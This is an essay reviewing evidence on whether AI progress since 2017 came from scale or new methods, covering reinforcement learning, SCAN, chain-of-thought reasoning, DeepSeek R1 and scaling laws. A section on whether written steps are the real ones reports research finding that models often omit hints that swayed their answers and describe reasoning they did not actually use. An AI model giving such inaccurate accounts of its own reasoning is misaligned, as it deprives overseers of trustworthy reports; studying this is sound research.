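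In September 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Veo 3, a generative video model, could do many visual tasks that nobody had trained it for. Given a picture of a small maze and an instruction, it produced a video of a correct route within ten attempts in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. This looks much like what happened with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it is the best argument against LeCun's later view that predicting every detail is a dead end. But drawing a path through a maze is a long way from controlling a robot, and ten attempts leave some room for luck.

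### Is reward still only the cherry?

In LeCun's cake analogy, reinforcement learning was the cherry, the smallest part. Since late 2024, companies have used a great deal of reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning. Whether this refutes him depends on whether the cherry's size stands for a share of the information, the computation or the useful ability, which are very different things.

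Reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, provides even less information than he thought. If a program checks only the final answer, each attempt produces one reward, worth at most 1 bit. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times larger. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a reinforcement learning run that generated 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 trained on, would include 30 million attempts. It would therefore provide at most 30 million bits, a little more than twice the information in the ImageNet labels.

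Even 1 bit is only possible when the model succeeds half the time. If p is its chance of success, the average information in a reward is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.08 bits. A model that never succeeds learns nothing, so pre-training has to come first. Ord called these figures ceilings. A program can also give partial credit, and many of the bits in web text have very little value.

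The amount of computation used after pre-training, relative to pre-training itself, varies widely among models. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its base model into the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, roughly 5% of what pre-training had taken. For V3.2, in December, it reported using more than 10% as much computation after pre-training as during it. xAI said in July 2025 that it had done reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". In early 2026, the software company Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that its coding model had taken more computation after pre-training than during it.

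The figures for the largest models are mostly guesses. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) first put the share of reinforcement learning above 50%. After a reader questioned this, he lowered it to 20% and said he had no reliable source. The share also depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic or chip time. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that pre-training uses 15 to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%. At the middle of those ranges, reinforcement learning that accounts for a fifth of the arithmetic takes a third of the chip time.

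Companies spend heavily on rewards even though they seem to teach models so little. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, pointed out that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, which is basically impossible in pre-training. He explained that most of the information in pre-training concerns details like the exact wording of a sentence, while a reward is entirely about success at the task. As evidence, he noted that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives the model something to learn from at every token.

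In an example from the discussion of Byrnes's post, pre-training raises the chance of solving a problem from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and rewards then raise it to 90%. Pre-training has multiplied the probability by 10⁹⁷, which is about 322 bits, and rewards have multiplied it by 900, which is about 10 bits. For a user, though, nearly all the benefit comes with the last 10 bits. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports something similar in real models, where a few bits can be enough to bring out an existing ability, but teaching a new one is a different process.

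By this third measure, useful ability, the cherry has grown a lot. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of tests rose almost twice as fast in the last two years it covered as in the two before. The speed-up, in April 2024, roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but the timing doesn't show that they caused it, since the companies were changing other things as well.

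Pre-training still mattered. Rush reported in *A technical report on Composer 2* that, for this later Cursor model, better prediction before reinforcement learning led to better performance after it. Ord suspected that language models get their broad knowledge almost entirely from pre-training, while rewards make them very good at the tasks their makers choose. If so, LeCun was right about where generality comes from. But if he meant that reinforcement learning, the cherry on his cake, would stay a small part of the work, he was wrong, and the Black Forest cake of 2017 was a better picture than the sponge.

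A company can train a second model to imitate the written reasoning of one that has already learned from rewards, so the second model learns by prediction what the first learned from rewards. Byrnes pointed out that this is much cheaper than training the second model with rewards. But some model has to learn from rewards first, and imitation can't improve the best model.

### What would settle it

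Successful language models all combine this training signal with large size, so another one won't show which deserves the credit. In a better test, similar to He's table, researchers would train video networks of several sizes with the same data and computation, changing only whether they predict pixels or abstract descriptions, and then compare how well robots plan with them. If the advantage of predicting abstract descriptions stayed the same or grew with size, LeCun's joint-embedding prediction would offer something that larger networks couldn't replace. If the advantage disappeared, his idea would look more like the built-in assumptions of capsules, which helped most when networks and data were small.

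The corresponding test for rewards would vary pre-training and reinforcement learning separately. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that this is hard with ordinary language models because the training text is too vast and uncontrolled for anyone to tell which stage produced a behaviour, and because trying many combinations of the two stages costs too much. The test would show whether a model with little pre-training can catch up if it gets enough reinforcement learning. If it can, rewards contribute more than the cake analogy suggests. If its progress stalls however much computation it gets, most of the learning still comes from prediction.

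## Did deliberate reasoning need a new architecture?

Around 2017, several of the doubters expected that making existing kinds of networks larger would not get them to reason step by step or recombine familiar parts in new ways. Bengio argued this most fully. In the abstract of his 2019 lecture, he called for "novel deep architectures and training frameworks" to handle System 2 tasks, in which he included reasoning, planning and systematic generalization. Training has changed a great deal since then, but the architecture has changed much less. The language models that companies now train with rewards write out their reasoning before they answer.

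### SCAN, a test of new combinations

The best experimental support for the expectation came from Brenden Lake, who had argued with DeepMind about built-in knowledge, and Marco Baroni of Facebook. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Thirteen words and a small grammar produce 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation, so a learner who knows the rules can translate all of them.

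Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent network configurations, half of them with attention. When they picked 80% of the commands at random for training, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. When trained on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tested on those that take 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8% right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, along with all the combinations of "walk", "run" and "look". A person who knows what "walk twice" means and learns "jump" can also jump twice, but the best network got only 1.2% of the new combinations right. Training on eight combinations with "jump" raised this to 38.3%, and training on 32 raised it to 88.4%. The network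 evidently relied on similar examples and had not learned a general rule for "twice".

Lake and Baroni thought neural networks lacked the ability to extract rules such as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x). They suggested training networks on many related tasks to teach them how to learn, or giving them more structure, such as modules and a separate memory.

The result held up fairly well. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed it with new combinations of words the network already knew well. Convolutional networks did better, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests they hadn't learned the rules either. The length test was partly another test of new combinations. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) pointed out that about 80% of the test's long commands contain a pattern like "walk around left thrice",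 which takes 24 actions by itself, too many to occur in training.

SCAN was limited evidence against scale from the start, though. The networks tested had at most two layers of 400 units, none was a transformer, and all were trained only on SCAN commands.

### How later models did on SCAN

Size alone did not solve the length test. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) lists a score of 8.2% for a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on SCAN, lower than the score of Lake and Baroni's small network. The same table lists 99.7% for a method called least-to-most prompting.

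*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) got this result from a relative of GPT-3 without changing its weights. The prompt had eight examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of translating commands. With ordinary worked examples, the same model got about 16% right. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits this into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in order, keeping each translation in the prompt to help with the next.

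People had worked out how to split the commands, so the experiment shows that a transformer can apply rules of this kind to new cases, but gives much less evidence about whether it can discover them. SCAN is also a problematic test for a model trained on much of the web, because the model has already learned that jumping is an action like walking or running. Lake and Baroni's networks had no way to learn this. One could call this cheating, or an example of how more varied data makes fewer situations new.

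In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried the learning-to-learn approach they had suggested earlier. They trained a small standard transformer on a long series of tasks in which word meanings kept changing, so memorising them was useless. Its error on new combinations with "jump" fell below 1%, but it still failed the length test completely.

Networks that learn SCAN from scratch still struggle with long outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding correct translations worked better than training a model to imitate them, but accuracy fell once the output was longer than about 26 actions. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a model with more built-in structure that reached 99.59% after training on randomly generated grammars, while ordinary transformers trained on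 SCAN itself failed to generalize to longer sequences. *CompoST* (2025) reviews similar tests and reports consistent difficulty across architectures, including large transformers.

Bengio's claim that structure helps a learner with little data therefore still holds on SCAN. But the large model passed the length test without any new structure, as long as it wrote down intermediate results.

### Asking for the steps

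Least-to-most prompting refined an idea published in January 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models eight example word problems in which a few sentences of working, now called a chain of thought, came before the answer. The examples raised the score of Google's largest model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, from 18% to 57% on a set of school mathematics problems. Models below about 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing, because they wrote fluent explanations that made no sense.

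A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the question. On one set of arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 18% to 79%.

Nobody had altered either network. Both had learned to reason in writing from textbooks and web forums, where many people do so, but had mostly not used the ability. Scale mattered a lot, since the small models couldn't reason this way, but so did a way of using the networks that nobody had built into them.

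### Why writing adds computation

Writing helps for a mathematical reason. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the network has layers, the network may be unable to solve it in one pass, however much information it has stored.

In repeated squaring, for example, each step squares the previous result, divides by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. Starting from 5 and dividing by 77 gives 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. With a large divisor whose factors are unknown, nobody has published a shortcut to the thousandth result. A network that has to answer at once must fit all thousand squarings into its layers. One that writes each result down can do one squaring at a time, because every token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer. A network with L layers that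 writes T tokens can run up to L × T layers in sequence.

Enlarging a network is a poor way to let it compute in more sequential steps. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but only twice as many layers, 96 instead of 48. Most of the growth made it wider, which lets it do more things at once but not more things in succession. GPT-3 can take more steps by writing more text, because it runs through all 96 layers for each token, or 960,000 layers for 10,000 tokens.

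William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth, answering in one pass with ordinary numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems if the layers may get wider as the input gets longer. If the transformer can first write a number of tokens that grows as a polynomial of the input length, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Writing these tokens lets it solve more problems only if the two classes are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody had proved at the time.

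In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result and tested it on small transformers, using tasks that included repeated squaring. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on these serial problems, especially when the transformers had few layers.

These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, and a model can fill thousands of tokens with nonsense. But they support the doubters on one point: a transformer that has to answer immediately lacks something that deliberate reasoning needs, and making it wider doesn't supply it.

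### Rewarding right answers

Prompting could bring out only the kind of reasoning that people had written down, and human solutions usually leave out the false starts. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-4o had solved 12% of the 2024 problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI reported that the score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish the method.

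DeepSeek published one in January 2025. It began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters that had learned mainly by predicting text, and trained it as follows:

1. Give the model a problem in mathematics or programming whose answer a program can check.
2. Have it write several complete attempts, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. Reward an attempt if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, with a small extra reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
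4. Compare each reward r_i with those of the other attempts at the same problem: A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).
5. Use backpropagation to make every token in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

Suppose that four of 16 attempts are right, and ignore the small reward for layout. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common failure. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

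This loop contains no rule about how to reason. The reward for a right answer is the same whether the model found it by algebra, by trying cases or by luck. Even so, the attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and the model increasingly checked its work or tried another approach. This version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME. When it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%.

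R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on several thousand readable examples. It then ran a round of reinforcement learning, had the model write many more solutions, used the good ones for supervised training, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with V3, the ordinary chat model made from the same base, and with the full version of o1.

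| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 71.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (contest problems) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1% | 73.3% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |

DeepSeek also reported that it had tried a second network that scored each step of the reasoning and a tree search like AlphaGo's, but neither had worked. The tree search struggled because there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game of Go. Many researchers had thought that reasoning would need methods like these, but at least in this case the plain method did better.

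### How far reasoning has come

By late 2026, models that reason in writing were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In September OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

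In October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026), a physics blog post, traces this kind of theory to work by Yang and Mills in 1954. Physicists use it to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) says that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

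*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test in theoretical physics, is closer to what Bengio meant by systematic generalization. It contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists, many of whom took a calculation from a recent paper and changed its conditions. One problem is based on a black hole calculation published for a five-dimensional spacetime and requires the result in four dimensions. To solve it, a physicist has to find the paper, adapt the equations and write a program that handles the points where they become singular. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it.

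These are new combinations of known techniques, which is roughly what SCAN tests with "jump" and "twice". Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that some answers had leaked, since a few contributors had used AI on their own problems. They also stressed that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has constructed a theory and asked the right question about it. As of October, AI agents working alone had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

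METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on long tasks, mostly in software. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on each task and then fitted a curve to a model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that probability is one half. It was about an hour for the best models of March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

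METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times are those of capable newcomers to a project, and that models do worse on messier work. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model succeeds at half of everything people do in 27 hours, or that it works for that long. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend looks solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

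Judgement has improved less. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is about what one would expect from training on answers that a program can check.

### The case for Bengio

A reasoning model works much like Bengio's 2017 sketch, in which a large unconscious state yields one short thought at a time. In a transformer, the large state is the thousands of numbers in each layer. The model uses them to select one token out of perhaps 100,000, which is at most 17 bits of information. It adds the token to the text so far, which serves as memory, and starts the next pass from there. Bengio's formula also includes random numbers, and the model likewise picks its tokens partly at random,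 which lets it try different approaches to the same problem.

The bottleneck is only partial, since later tokens can also attend to the vectors computed for earlier ones. But each layer can use only vectors from lower layers, so a result computed in the top layer can reach the lower layers only through a written token.

Bigger pre-training alone did not produce deliberate reasoning. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which did not write out a long chain of thought before answering. It solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, compared with the 9.3% that OpenAI then listed for GPT-4o. The much smaller and cheaper o3-mini, trained to reason, solved 87.3%. Anyone who had bet in 2019 that enlarging GPT-2 would be enough would have struggled to explain that gap.

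Modules have also partly returned. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small networks called experts and activates eight of them for each token, along with one more that is always on. Bengio's group had built networks in 2019 that activated a few modules at a time. DeepSeek used experts mainly to save computation, however, and nobody assigned an expert to a variable or a rule.

The agents that proved theorems in 2026 also used outside tools, such as search and proof checkers. A proof checker does part of what Bengio's verifier network was meant to do, which was to compare thoughts with what turned out to be true. But proof checkers are separate programs, and mathematicians had been using them for decades.

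### The case against him

Almost none of the components Bengio proposed were necessary. R1 has no built-in sparse factor graph, no variables that stand for causes, and no module for selecting what to think about. It is a transformer trained by backpropagation, first to predict text and then to get answers right. GPT-2 already had the bottleneck that looks so much like Bengio's conscious state, since it also wrote one token at a time, a design OpenAI chose for generating text.

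Bengio had also recommended leaving language out of early experiments. The successful models learned their concepts from human text, and they had also learned to work through problems in sentences before anyone rewarded them for it.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that reinforcement learning may add less than it seems to. They let models make up to several hundred attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained with rewards did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when given many and often solved more problems. In these experiments, at least, the pre-trained network could already produce the useful lines of reasoning, and rewards made them much more likely to appear on the first attempt. This is harder to believe of the proofs of 2026, because no practical number of attempts by a 2024 base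 model would have produced them.

Model size also mattered. When DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a model with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 71.0% for the larger R1-Zero. When DeepSeek instead trained the small model to imitate R1's written solutions, it scored 72.6%. So a small network could do this kind of reasoning, but it learned it much less well through reinforcement learning alone.

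Bengio was right that larger networks of the same kind, used and trained in the same way, would not be enough, and his description of what deliberate reasoning looks like has held up well. He expected such reasoning to need new "architectures and training frameworks". It did need new training, but not an architecture designed for it.

### Longer and altered puzzles

Some researchers deny that these models reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. Near the point of failure they began to write less, although they were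 well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test didn't separate reasoning from writing out the answer. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, more than a model could print within its output limit. When he asked for a program to print the moves, models wrote one without difficulty. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models had been marked wrong for not solving them.

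The reply is only partly convincing. Models were already failing with about ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, and that many would have fitted. But even rare slips make a perfect solution unlikely over so many moves. If each move is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a perfect solution is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. Most people would also make a mistake if they tried to write out a thousand moves, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason. It is still odd that the models gave up early.

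Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 31 moves but not a river crossing puzzle with 11. They suspected that the web has many worked examples of the first and few of the second. An overlapping Apple group had found in 2024 that adding an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems cut accuracy by up to 65%. When a problem about counting kiwis picked over three days included the remark that "five of them were a bit smaller than average", several models subtracted those five from the total.

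This is evidence that models up to early 2025 relied on familiar patterns more than their scores suggested, as Lake and Baroni would have predicted. It does not generalise well to the models of late 2026. A system that merely repeated familiar solutions could not have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, and one that broke down after a few hundred steps would not have a time horizon of 27 hours. The newer models may still fail oddly on simple problems that look unusual, and benchmarks of well-posed problems are poor at finding such failures.

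### Whether the written steps are the real ones

The case for Bengio depends on the written reasoning leading to the answer, and sometimes it doesn't. In 2025 Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and R1 in 39%.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simpler example by tracing the calculations inside another Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

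Extra text can help a model solve a problem even if it contains no information about the solution. In a later test that prevented GPT-6 Astra from writing any reasoning, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy on contest mathematics from 77% to 89%. The extra tokens let the network do more calculations in parallel.

Networks are also getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the time horizon for answers given with no chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three minutes, with a wide margin of error, and rough estimates for GPT-6 Astra run from eight minutes to an hour. A larger network can evidently do in a single pass some of what Bengio assigned to System 2, much as a person with enough practice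 no longer needs to think about the steps. This is the best evidence that increasing a network's size can produce some of the abilities he thought it couldn't.

A time horizon of minutes is still far shorter than what models reach when they can write out their reasoning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with the theory. The written reasoning may be made up alongside the answer when a question is easy, but when a problem takes more sequential steps than the network has layers, the text has to contain at least some of the intermediate results, in plain words or in a disguised form.

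### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

The two readings lead to different predictions about a network that can take many steps without putting them into words. If Bengio is right about the bottleneck, compressing each thought into a sentence-like form should make reasoning more reliable, especially in unfamiliar situations. If the network only needs enough steps, words are just a convenient way to get them, and passing whole vectors between steps should work as well or better.

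Researchers could test this by training three groups of networks with the same data, rewards and number of steps. One group could write words, another could pass on vectors, and the third could have Bengio's modules and shared workspace built in. The networks should vary widely in size, and the test problems should combine familiar parts in ways that never occurred in training. If the built-in modules still gave an advantage in the largest networks, that would show that the architecture had been worth changing.

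In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta ran a small version of the first comparison. They trained GPT-2 to feed its last internal vector back in as the next input, in place of a word. On school mathematics problems it scored 34%, compared with 43% when it wrote its steps in words and 17% when it answered immediately. On logic puzzles that required planning a route through many connected facts, it scored 97% with vectors and 78% with words. They attributed this to a vector's ability to keep several possible next steps open, while a word commits the network to one. The puzzle result counts against limiting a network to one thought at a time, but GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and in 2022 networks of its size couldn't make much use of written reasoning.

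## How much of the progress since 2018 came from size?

The best models of 2026 are far bigger than GPT-2, but other things have also changed since 2017. Language models are now transformers, they learn from rewards on problems whose answers a program can check, and they train on better data. The doubters look right if these changes count as new ideas, but wrong if they count as ways of using more computation, in which case the whole period looks like another case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

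We can learn more by asking whether the methods of 2017 would match today's models, given the same computation, than by arguing over labels. If so, the later ideas were only conveniences. Otherwise, the extra computation the older methods would need is a measure of how much those ideas contributed.

Nobody has tested the methods of 2017 at full size, because it would mean spending a leading company's training budget on a method that everyone expects to do worse. Researchers have instead trained small networks and extrapolated, or fitted formulas to old results. The answer also depends heavily on whether "the methods of 2017" means a recurrent network or the transformer, which appeared in June of that year.

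### Scaling laws

Extrapolation is possible because a language model's loss follows fairly simple formulas, called scaling laws. The loss is the average penalty on the network's predictions of the next token, measured here with natural logarithms, and lower is better. Such formulas already fitted recurrent networks in 2017, when *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* found that two rather different recurrent designs improved with more text at almost the same rate, with an exponent of about −0.066. At that rate, halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much text.

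Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found one formula for each thing that might hold a network back:

- too few parameters: L = (N_c / N)^0.076
- too little data: L = (D_c / D)^0.095
- too little computation: L = (C_c / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, C is the amount of computation, and the other letters are constants. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Cutting the loss by 10% takes four times the parameters, or eight times the computation if the designer divides the computation well between a bigger network and longer training.

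The details of the design hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence that size matters, but only within one family of designs.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before the transformer. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did. Their predictions stopped improving roughly 100 tokens into the passage, while the transformers' predictions kept improving through the full 1,024-token context. So the transformer's advantage came from its use of distant text, which an LSTM has to compress into a running summary, and that advantage increased as the networks grew.

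OpenAI's formulas led the field to favour size too much. They implied that a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks at DeepMind and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted a single formula:

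L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little data. DeepMind tested the formula by training Chinchilla with about the same computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The table uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28).

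| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

With these constants, a network of unlimited size trained on Gopher's data would only have matched Chinchilla. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, and its lead on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, was more than seven percentage points. The field therefore had not lacked size in the narrow sense of parameter count.

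The formula's constants are somewhat uncertain. Other researchers later refitted the same results and got values that roughly halve the estimated harm from Gopher's shortage of data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts large training runs from small ones and found that its errors grew with the difference in computation between the two. This makes the formula less reliable for estimating how a method from 2017 would perform with the computation available in 2026.

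### Algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from the historical record. They collected results for about 231 models on standard collections of newspaper and Wikipedia text, and added the passage of time to the Chinchilla formula. In place of N and D, they used an "effective" size and an "effective" amount of data:

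N_eff = N · exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. If a model from 2020 does as well as an equally well-trained model from 2018 with twice the parameters, the 2020 model's effective size is double its real size.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, though anything from 4.5 to 14.3 months was consistent with the data. They calculated that better methods were worth about 22,000 times more computation from 2014 to 2023. Actual computation grew about a millionfold, which is somewhat under two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

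They also took particular pairs of models and divided the credit for the improvement from one to the other among the factors. Because the factors interact, they averaged each factor's gain over every possible order of adding them, a method called the Shapley value.

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
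| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Once the transformer existed, scaling accounted for nearly all the improvement in prediction up to GPT-3. This finding is among the evidence most favourable to size.

The 8.4-month rate also gives a rough answer to the test. At that rate, methods from early 2017 would have needed about 380 times as much computation as those of early 2023 to perform equally well. Computing budgets were doubling every six months, and bigger budgets and better methods together had the effect of multiplying computation by 380 roughly every two and a half years. So the old methods with a 2023 budget should have predicted text about as well as the models of mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared. That would have been very impressive in 2017, but well short of the models of 2023.

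Ho and colleagues gave good reasons to distrust this kind of extrapolation. They never observed a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, between two actual models. Better methods and bigger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. They also counted cleaner data as a better method. They estimated that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in computation, with a range from 3.3 to 46. Their main formula assumed that an improvement is equivalent to the same multiple of computation at every scale, which later work contradicts.

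### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to see whether they could account for the factor of 22,000. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which lacked four of the main improvements made since 2017. At small scale, all the changes they tested since the LSTM reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in total. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100.

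They found most of the missing gain when they increased the computation. The modern and retro transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the refinements since 2017 reduced the computation needed by about the same factor at every scale. LSTMs improved more slowly than either.

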